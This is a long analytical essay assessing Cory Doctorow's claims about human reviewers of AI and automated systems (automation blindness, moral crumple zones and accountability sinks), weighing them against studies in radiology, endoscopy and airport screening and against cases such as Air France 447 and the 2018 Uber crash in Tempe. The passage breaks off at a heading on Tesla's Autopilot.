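# Cory Doctorow on humans in the loop: automation blindness, moral crumple zones and accountability sinks

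## Doctorow's argument about humans in the loop

Cory Doctorow is a Canadian science fiction novelist and journalist who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse as their owners extract more profit from them.

Since at least 2022 he has also written about the "human in the loop", a person who reviews an automated system's outputs and can override them. Companies and governments that want to use AI for serious decisions often promise that this person will catch the mistake if the software misjudges a parent or misses a tumour. Doctorow thinks the promise is mostly false. He argues that the reviewer often cannot catch the mistakes and is there to take the blame for them.

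Doctorow uses two terms, which he credits to automation theory, for people who work with machines. A centaur is a person who gets help from a machine and decides how to use it. His example in *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* (April 2024) is driving his own car, which alerts him when he signals a turn with another vehicle in his blind spot. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine, at the machine's pace and on its terms. His example in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture he gave at the University of Washington in December 2025, is the Amazon delivery driver. Cameras track the driver's eyes and mouth, and the driver is needed only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch. That driver reviews nothing, so many reverse centaurs are not humans in the loop. A human in the loop who controls the pace of the work may also be a centaur.

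Doctorow thinks people can sometimes check a machine's work effectively. In *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* (October 2024), he described a project at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, to scan a large collection of journals on microfiche. Someone has to mark the first and last page of each journal and find its table of contents, which used to mean scrolling through many pages. Now AI marks the pages and an operator confirms the marks. Doctorow is happy with this arrangement, which he says is finishing years of work very quickly. He contrasts it with a child protection office where an algorithm recommends whether to take children from their parents and an official approves or overrides the recommendation. Drawing on a paper by the policy scholar Ben Green, he says this check does not work because officials defer to the algorithm and get out of practice at reasoning their way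 to a conclusion.

Doctorow attributes the difference mainly to the stakes, since a mislabelled journal hurts nobody. But ease of checking probably matters as much. The operator can see at a glance whether a page is a table of contents, while the official cannot tell from a recommendation whether a parent is neglectful and would have to repeat the inquiry. Doctorow comes close to making this point in the lecture, where he says that programmers can safely let AI write a web page's styling because they can check it by opening the page in a few browsers.

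### The premises

Put together from several posts and the lecture, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot stay vigilant for errors that rarely occur. Doctorow calls this automation blindness, and his stock example is the airport screener who spots water bottles all day and misses the guns that testers smuggle through.
2. AI errors are hard to spot, because a system that produces the statistically likeliest output also produces the likeliest-looking mistakes.
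3. AI pays for its buyer only if a few people check a great deal of output.
4. Someone must still answer for the errors that get through.
5. So the checker's real job is to take the blame.

Doctorow makes the point about camouflaged errors most fully in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* (April 2024), where he describes a code library that did not exist. AI coding tools kept inserting a reference to "huggingface-cli", the name the real library would have had if its developers had followed the usual naming conventions. A security researcher published a harmless package under that name, and numerous companies built it into their software because their reviewers had not noticed the error. Human programmers' mistakes tend to look erratic, but this one was hard to spot because the false name fit the conventions better than the real one did.

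Doctorow overstates what this example shows. In the lecture he calls such bugs "literally statistically indistinguishable" from working code, but anyone who looks up the library's name can find out who published it and when. The example supports only the narrower claim that a person reading the code quickly will miss this kind of error. The bug's resemblance to working code matters much less where there is an easy independent test.

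Doctorow's economic premise, from the same April post, is that careful review cancels the savings from automation. A firm that replaces one programmer with AI and then hires two people to read the AI's code closely has saved nothing. By Doctorow's account, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 well-paid monitors for each car, where an ordinary taxi has one badly paid driver. A buyer who wants to save money therefore has to settle for hasty review.

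The microfiche project is a counterexample to the premise as stated, because one operator checks the AI's work properly and the Archive still saves years of labour. The saving depends on how long a proper check takes compared with doing the task. If it takes a hundredth of the time, one careful reviewer can cover the output of a hundred workers. If checking means doing the task again, the saving disappears. Doctorow's argument applies to jobs where checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, and he thinks most of the jobs AI companies most want to sell into are of this kind.

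### The radiology sales pitch

Doctorow's main example is reading X-rays. He had argued in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, in December 2023, that a radiologist with AI support should spend as long on each image as before and only then check whether the software agrees. In the lecture, he turns this into two stories about Kaiser, the American health system that treats him.

In one scenario, Kaiser buys an AI tool and tells its radiologists, who each read about 100 X-rays a day, to look again whenever the software flags a possible missed tumour. They then read 98 a day. Kaiser pays more and finds more cancers. These radiologists are centaurs. Doctorow, who told the audience that he had a treatable cancer, says he would be delighted with this arrangement.

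In Doctorow's other example, a salesman tells Kaiser's chief executive that firing nine in ten of its radiologists would save $20 million a year. Kaiser would pay the salesman's company $10 million of that and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists would oversee the AI's diagnoses, and they would be at fault if it missed a tumour, because "It's their signature on the diagnosis."

Doctorow does not calculate the pace this implies, but his figures allow an estimate. Ten radiologists reading 100 images each get through 1,000 a day. If only one remains and the volume stays the same, that person oversees all 1,000. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves about 29 seconds per image, compared with nearly five minutes before.

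The result depends heavily on the "nine in ten" figure. Doctorow's 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, uses a lower one. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, quotes a passage in which investors are betting that employers can fire half their workers. Firing half would leave each radiologist with 200 images a day and about two minutes 24 seconds for each, which is rushed but not obviously impossible.

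To make up for the drop from 100 images to 98, a hospital needs about 2% more radiologist time. The book gives the average American radiologist's salary as $360,000, so the extra time costs roughly $7,300 a year per radiologist, plus the software. A hospital that worries about missed tumours, or the lawsuits that follow them, might well pay that, so the economic premise looks too strong as a claim about what buyers will accept.

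The argument is stronger as a claim about what investors need. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) describes how the book explains Morgan Stanley's $16 trillion estimate of AI's worth. If the employers of 32,000 American radiologists, paid $360,000 each, gave an AI vendor 80% of that for the same work, the vendor would receive $9.2 billion a year. The same calculation is then repeated for every other occupation. Money on that scale has to come out of wages. A second-opinion tool could be a good product that hospitals are glad to have and still fall far short of justifying the investment.

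Doctorow made up the sales call, so it doesn't show whether hospitals have behaved as the salesman hopes. Testing that would take staffing figures showing whether hospitals that bought the software now employ fewer radiologists, each covering more scans. His argument about radiology does not rest on such figures. In June 2026 an interviewer on the news programme Democracy Now! put it to him that leading cancer specialists see AI as a way to augment radiologists and "absolutely not" to replace them. He answered "Totally", and moved on to the $1.4 trillion that he says the industry has spent. Given that answer, his radiology example is a forecast of what employers will do if the investors are to get their money back, rather than an account of what employers are known to be doing.

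### How the claim hardened

Doctorow's argument was at first about attention rather than blame. In October 2022 he wrote that nobody would buy an AI system that only made recommendations for a person to evaluate. Either it would work badly and the buyer would throw it away, or it would work so well that the inattentive human "button-mashes 'OK' every time". This version of the argument left open who benefits.

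In August 2023, Doctorow's *Supervised AI isn't* discussed a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa that recommended the city's food bank to tourists. Microsoft blamed human error, not unsupervised AI. Doctorow read this as an admission that a person had been overseeing the AI that wrote the guide. He called the human in the loop "a figleaf" and described low-paid reviewers as props in a confidence trick. According to Doctorow, AI's boosters point to these reviewers to justify the industry's trillion-dollar valuations, without mentioning automation blindness.

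In two posts from April 2024, Doctorow described blame moving from AI to workers and from companies to AI. At the start of the month he wrote that profitable AI would turn the human in the loop into "the crumple-zone for a robot", an image he borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who uses it for operators who take the blame for systems they barely control. Later that month he described employers shifting blame onto "an unpunishable AI" and Air Canada's chatbots absorbing customers' anger. Blame can move both ways, but if a company can just as well blame the software, it has less need of a person to blame, which weakens the argument that human checkers are there to take the blame.

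In the October 2024 post, Doctorow asked whether accountability sinks are deliberate: "what if the accountability sink is a feature and not a bug". The term comes from the writer Dan Davies, who uses it for an arrangement that leaves no one answerable for a decision. Doctorow applies it to a person who takes the blame for a machine. If such sinks are deliberate, governments that need to cut costs may also be cutting corners at the expense of people with little influence, and leaving their operators to take the blame.

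Eleven months later, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (September 2025), Doctorow turned the question into an assertion. He discussed a summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst that recommended books a chatbot had invented. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media had noticed that one freelancer wrote nearly all of the 64-page supplement. When Koebler worked on similar lists as an intern, three interns shared the job, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concluded that the freelancer "was being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes", though he grants in the same post that he does not know whether the freelancer's boss required AI. The workload is good evidence that nobody could have checked the lists properly, but weak evidence of what the publisher intended.

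In the December 2025 lecture, Doctorow then made the claim about radiologists as a profession, saying that their job "isn't really to oversee the AI's work, it's to take the blame".

The book came out in June 2026, and the passages that reviewers quote from it are more about power than about blame. Solove quotes Doctorow's advice to look at "the power relationships of the people who use the device" rather than its technical characteristics. Kilian, in *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, cites the book's account of Amazon's programmers, who were once pampered and now proofread code that AI wrote. The lecture's claim is still in the book, where one of the reverse centaurs is a junior associate whose main use is to take the blame when an AI system fails. *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA), also lists dodging accountability among the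 old motives that the book attributes to executives, along with cutting costs and weakening unions. In an interview that McGuirk (2026) published that July as *Cory Doctorow*, Doctorow talked about skill, saying that people who only oversee an AI's work gradually lose the ability to catch its errors.

The firmer wording still leaves a gap in the argument. Even if reviewers do miss errors and employers do blame them, blame is the *purpose* of the job only if the employer knows that the check is useless and wants it anyway. Doctorow's own lecture offers a different explanation, that a salesman has talked the boss into buying AI that cannot do the work. A boss who believes the salesman also believes that the radiologist's review is worth something, and so has been duped rather than setting out to hire a scapegoat. The executive in the Kaiser story does know, because the salesman says who will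 be blamed, but Doctorow wrote the salesman's lines.

### A passing stage?

Reviewers have mostly liked the book's diagnosis. Solove, a law professor, calls the book essential, while the Washington Monthly thought it worthwhile but less substantial than Doctorow's previous book. ICWA found the analysis compelling but the practical advice thin. The technology writer Daniel Miessler had already raised a more basic objection in December 2025, days after the lecture.

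Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, loves the image of the reverse centaur but thinks Doctorow mistakes a temporary stage of automation for its end point. Miessler expects delivery workers, who used to drive a car, to sit first in one that mostly drives itself, then in one that needs them only occasionally, until a robot does the whole job. Miessler places the reverse centaur about three-quarters of the way through this process. Miessler accepts Doctorow's point about blame, calling it "quite nasty", but argues that the jobs will disappear permanently and that telling people the bubble will burst leaves them unprepared.

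If Miessler is right, the economic premise will stop holding, because a buyer whose AI needs no checking does not have to choose between careful review and cheap review. Someone would still have to answer for errors, though, and Miessler does not say who that will be once there are no radiologists. Even a passing stage could also last a long time and harm patients.

The disagreement is about how reliable AI will become, and Doctorow used to be more tentative on this question. In *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* he considered the claim that more training data would stop AI from making things up, so that it could do high-stakes work with no human in the loop. He called this hotly contested and said he did not know enough about AI to judge between the sides, though he expected good training data to become scarce and expensive. He expresses no such doubt in the book. "AI companies are selling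 the replacement of workers with chatbots," he writes, "but chatbots just can't do workers' jobs."

### The link to catastrophic risk

Doctorow is equally sure that AI will not escape human control and destroy humanity, and he thinks warnings that it will help to sell the product. "Throwing GPUs and training data at AI isn't going to make a superintelligence," he writes in the book, referring to the chips that AI models run on. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (June 2023), he criticized a widely reported story about a US Air Force simulation in which an AI drone killed its own operator. No such simulation had taken place; the colonel who told the story had been describing a thought experiment. Doctorow argued that the story appealed to people because it had a business model. He told Red Pepper in 2026 that people who fret about AI becoming God add to the hype that attracts investors' money. Larkin (2026),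 in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, sums up his position as wanting people to be angry about tech monopoly but "not blindly terrified of AI".

A reader can accept nearly everything Doctorow says about oversight and still reject this part. A company's profit from a warning is a reason to trust the company less, but it does not make the warning false, and plenty of people with nothing to sell give the same one. Doctorow also ties his remark about superintelligence to a denial that a "word-guessing app" could be conscious. That denial is beside the point, because a system could pursue a harmful goal or escape supervision without being conscious.

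Doctorow's argument about oversight is logically independent of his position on what future machines will be able to do. The oversight argument is about how people behave when they check a machine that is usually right, and about what their employers gain. Both draw on his picture of AI as a word-guesser, but the oversight argument doesn't need it, because a tired reviewer will miss a plausible mistake whatever produced it.

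Doctorow's argument about oversight works against his dismissal of catastrophic AI risk in one respect. Human review is one of the safeguards people propose for powerful AI. If reviewers defer to the machine, lose their skills and work under time pressure, that safeguard is weak, and it gets weaker as the machine becomes more reliable. If someone builds a dangerous system, the people assigned to watch it are then less likely to stop it, though the argument doesn't show that anyone will build one. Anyone who believes Doctorow about radiologists therefore has a reason to worry more about catastrophic risk. Doctorow avoids that conclusion only because he is certain that such systems are not coming.

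## Automation blindness: why people miss a machine's rare errors

In August 2023 Doctorow wrote that people are "neurologically incapable" of staying alert for rare events. He says that practice wires brain cells together, and that the brain puts those cells to other uses once the practice stops. He thinks this is why airport screeners miss guns, and he calls the limit "inescapable".

Doctorow says automation specialists call this "automation blindness". Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, mostly use other terms. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines one of them, "complacency", as monitoring a system less than the job requires and missing failures as a result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines another, "automation bias", as over-relying on a system even when other information contradicts it. Doctorow used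 that standard term himself in an October 2024 post on his blog, Pluralistic.

Doctorow uses "automation blindness" for four effects with different causes. People's attention fades during a long watch, they miss some things simply because those things are rare, they defer to a machine's recommendation, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The differences matter when choosing a remedy, since a rest break might restore someone's attention but won't bring back a lost skill.

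Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied chemical plants and power stations, had already raised this worry in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. The operator gets little practice, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, which is the opposite of what Doctorow expects AI's buyers to do.

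### Fading attention and rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on attention in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported each time it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

Real jobs show a similar decline. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work in which performance dropped within 5 to 15 minutes. They think watching a machine for rare failures is perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention. But they are more careful than Doctorow about the biology, and consider a hard ceiling on attention plausible but not decisively established. Caffeine and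 the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decline, and experienced operators can sometimes compensate for it. Mackworth's volunteers did poorly but were far from "incapable", since they were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end of two hours.

People also miss things simply because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This is good evidence for Doctorow's point about screeners, but not for his explanation that the brain reassigns its cells. The effect appears within a single experiment, which is probably too fast for that. More likely, people who keep finding nothing learn to give up the search sooner.

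The red-team results that Doctorow mentions are harder to interpret, because nobody measured how the same screeners would have done if weapons had been common. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That 96% failure rate is so far above the 30% in the laboratory that rarity probably doesn't explain all of it. In one test, a screener patted down a tester and missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back, an error that didn't involve reading X-rays.

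A baggage screener isn't supervising a machine's decisions, either. Doctorow's argument also depends on people getting worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine gets better, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. But in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time, and reliability barely affected their ability to spot failures. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* likewise found that people's minds wandered about as much whether the automation was reliable or not.

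Neither of these results refutes Doctorow. A display that is right 95% of the time still fails once in 20 cases, so its errors aren't rare. The 96 participants also watched all three displays at once and seem to have trusted them as a group, which would hide any difference between them. Someone watching a system that fails once in 10,000 cases could plausibly do much worse.

### Deferring to the machine

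Automation bias occurs even when errors are common. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify. Each came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

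These effects are large, even though the system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which gave the radiologists plenty of errors to notice. No patient's health depended on their answers, which may have made them more willing to follow the system's advice. The experiment is strong evidence that expert readers will follow bad advice, but we can infer little from it about how often they do so in a clinic.

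Reviewers seem to show automation bias even when they aren't overworked. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe drugs in nine scenarios with the help of software. The students made more errors when the software was wrong, and neither interruptions nor harder tasks changed the size of the bias. If that holds for working doctors, giving reviewers fewer interruptions and simpler cases won't be enough to stop them deferring to the software.

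People are particularly bad at noticing when a machine should have raised an alarm and didn't. In the display experiment, participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Sánchez describes a similar result for ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the closest thing here to a direct test of Doctorow's claim because it compares the same readers on the same missed cancers.

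### Losing the skill

Doctorow's 2026 book also cites a study in a Lancet journal as an example of automation blindness. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

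That is a worrying drop in a short time, but Sánchez points out that the study had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the clinics. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

The Polish study measured how doctors performed with the AI switched off, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, so it supports a different claim from the one Doctorow uses it for. Doctors find more with the AI on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also covers, AI assistance raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Deskilling becomes a problem for oversight when the software misses a growth that the doctor would once have seen unaided, but the Polish study didn't measure how often that happened.

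### Errors that look right

Doctorow's second premise, that AI errors are hard to spot because they look like correct output, would make all of this worse. His evidence is the fake "huggingface-cli" package. In his first account of the episode, Doctorow wrote that thousands of developers had downloaded the package automatically as they compiled their code. This weakens the example, because a developer who runs an install command without reading it was not fooled by a well-disguised error. The episode is evidence that people skip checks, which is a real danger, but not of how well they spot errors when they do check.

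Medical experiments give better evidence that fluent mistakes get past people who are paying attention. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, despite the course. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

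But people make plausible mistakes too. In another experiment, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctorow's contrast between machine errors and erratic human ones may hold for mistyped library names, but a confident colleague's wrong diagnosis seems to mislead doctors about as much as a chatbot's.

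### Worse supervision, fewer mistakes

Even if people get worse at supervising AI as it improves, the number of harmful mistakes can still fall. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 100 get through. A better version gets only 50 wrong, but the reviewer has grown complacent and catches just 40% of them, so 30 get through. Even with no review at all, the better version would let through 50 errors, half as many as the original system did with an attentive reviewer.

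This depends on the AI improving faster than the reviewer declines. If the error rate fell only to 2%, the same loss of vigilance would let 120 errors through, more than at the start. Missed errors can also rise because the company produces more. Doctorow notes that nobody buys a language model to write one travel article when it can write a million. If a company uses the better version to produce ten times as much, 0.3% of 100,000 outputs is 300 missed errors, three times the original number.

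The errors that remain may also be the ones people are worst at catching. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of the same mammography software. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of the cancers that came to light only between screenings. The upgrade therefore helped mainly with cancers that screening was already finding.

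Error rates differ too much between tasks for one figure to settle whether supervision matters. Sánchez reports that a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it, and that about 88% of its alerts were false. By contrast, GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long overtaken, scored 92% on a set of difficult written cases, while doctors scored 74% without it and 76% with it. The doctors who used it would have scored higher by copying its answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, though the researchers did not test this. If so, a human in the loop can do harm by overruling a machine that is right, as well as by deferring to one that is wrong.

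An AI with a human reviewer ultimately has to be compared with people working without AI. When Doctorow remarked that humans are "wildly imperfect" and bad at supervising AI, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that they were wildly imperfect before AI too, and everyone dealt with it. In the invented example, both versions of the AI with a reviewer are an improvement if unaided workers get 3% of cases wrong, but neither is if they get 0.1% wrong. As a real baseline, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German breast screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each examination.

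### Can anything be done about it?

To counter this, airports have long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. Doctorow is therefore wrong that screeners practise on weapons only in exercises or when a passenger forgets a gun. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers keep finding targets when they became rare again. But American screeners were already seeing planted images when they failed the 2015 tests, so the method does not solve the problem.

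A more promising approach is to show people the AI's opinion only after they have formed their own. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a panel discussion even when the radiologists had seen nothing wrong. This worked better than conventional reading. Radiologists can't defer to advice they haven't seen or be reassured by a missing alert. The method is close to the second opinion that Doctorow favours, and it has the drawback he predicts, since adding an AI to two radiologists doesn't save the radiologists any time.

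Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose dividing the work between AI and radiologists instead. One of their proposals, described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, is to let AI clear some normal scans alone and send the abnormal ones to a radiologist. No one would then supervise the AI on the scans it clears. For driving, *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019) lists avoiding the supervisory role altogether as the first of six solutions. This makes sense where the machine is good enough to work alone, but it removes human review as a safeguard.

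### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, is the best test of whether automation blindness ruins results in practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

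| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, and the hospitals found more cancer. Together, these results are a serious problem for Doctorow's economic premise. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as hoping that radiologists would spend the time saved on other clinical work, but a hospital could also employ fewer radiologists.

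The evidence on missed cancers is less decisive than the evidence on detection. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. That small drop could be chance, and the trial was designed only to rule out AI being more than 20% worse on this measure, which it did. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some of them may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

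MASAI shared several of the conditions that Doctorow thinks make oversight fail. Cancer was rare, at about six cases per 1,000 women. Screening is also repetitive work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in the German programme may read hundreds of images a week. The Swedish radiologists could see the AI's output and may well have deferred to it. The trial measured how many cancers the radiologists and the AI caught together, not how many of the AI's errors the radiologists noticed, so its good results are compatible with the poor supervision in the British reader study. The results count against the idea that inattentive supervisors must lead to worse outcomes, but they don't show that the radiologists were attentive.

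Other conditions were missing. The radiologists looked at the images themselves rather than approving a written diagnosis, and could check suspicious areas by examining them. The AI also sent the examinations most likely to show cancer to two readers, which made cancer less rare in the examinations that got the most attention. Most importantly, the labour saving came from dropping second readings, not from making anyone read faster. A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan has no second reading to drop, so it could save labour only by giving that radiologist less time per scan or by leaving some scans to the AI alone, and MASAI tested neither.

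## Moral crumple zones: blaming the operator of an automated vehicle

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

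### Air France 447

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without that reading, so it handed control to the pilots, in a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The other pilot tried to correct this, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Eventually the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

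The two junior pilots had flown mostly in Airbuses that largely fly themselves, so they had little practice at flying by hand when they suddenly had to. Elish's argument also relies on the certification rules, under which an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the software on Flight 447 had not failed, so the failure had to be the pilots'. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training, but American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

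The pilots made fatal mistakes, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. She argues that the design, the training and the rules made those mistakes more likely, but that the people responsible for the design, training and rules did not share the blame. But control comes in degrees, and she gives no test for how little of it an operator must have had before the blame is unfair. The concept is therefore a good reason to look beyond the operator, but it doesn't show how much of the fault lies elsewhere.

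### Accident or design

Elish writes that a person can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". She studies how the press and the public assign blame, not theories of legal liability, though she thinks public perceptions can influence official reports. She does not oppose automation, which she says has made flying much safer.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When technicians typed commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose and then displayed an error, as though it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had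 no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain. She therefore expects operators to attract blame mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

Doctorow's claim is much stronger than Elish's. She argues that when nobody has clear responsibility for a failure, the nearest operator gets the blame, whether or not anyone planned it. Doctorow calls the human in the loop "the crumple-zone for a robot" and argues that the business can't make money without a person in that position. Elish offers no evidence that Airbus kept pilots in the cockpit so that it could blame them. The closest she comes is a remark that certifying autopilots to work only under certain conditions is a "liability shield" as well as a practical measure.

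### The driving instructor

Doctorow applies the idea to cars by comparing self-driving with the blind-spot alert he likes. He is already driving when the alert beeps, so it adds a second check to his own. If the car drives and he supervises, he has to provide the second check. He cites qntm, a pseudonymous science fiction writer and programmer, who wrote that self-driving cars replace driving with "the experience of being a driving instructor". Doctorow adds that instructing is harder than driving, and harder still when the pupil makes mistakes at computer speed.

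Staying alert is harder for the supervisor of an automated car than the comparison with a driving instructor suggests. An instructor has every reason to stay alert because learners make mistakes, but a car that has driven well for months gives its supervisor no such reason. Computer speed seems to matter less than Doctorow thinks, because in many of the crashes investigators have studied, an attentive person would have had several seconds to react.

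### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but, according to Bus and Motorcoach News, never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was incompatible with Uber's software. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber's Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and the company had cut its test drivers from two per car to one five months before the crash.

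Vasquez, however, was looking down towards her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to address their "automation complacency".

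The crash had several causes, but the legal consequences fell mainly on Vasquez. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and a county prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and Newsday (2023) reported that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

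This case fits Elish's concept in that only the operator faced criminal punishment for a crash with several causes. Careful investigation had moved blame away from the operator with the Therac-25, but this case suggests that it doesn't always do so, since prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months after the NTSB had set out Uber's failings. But Vasquez was not powerless, because she could have watched the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. A better question is whether Uber could reasonably expect one person alone in the car to keep watching software that usually worked. A colleague in the next seat might well have noticed that Vasquez had stopped watching.

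None of this shows that Uber employed Vasquez to take the blame. The company needed somebody to stop the car when its unfinished software failed. The findings suggest that Uber was careless about whether the safety driver could do the job, which is a serious fault but different from Doctorow's claim about the driver's purpose.

### Tesla's Autopilot

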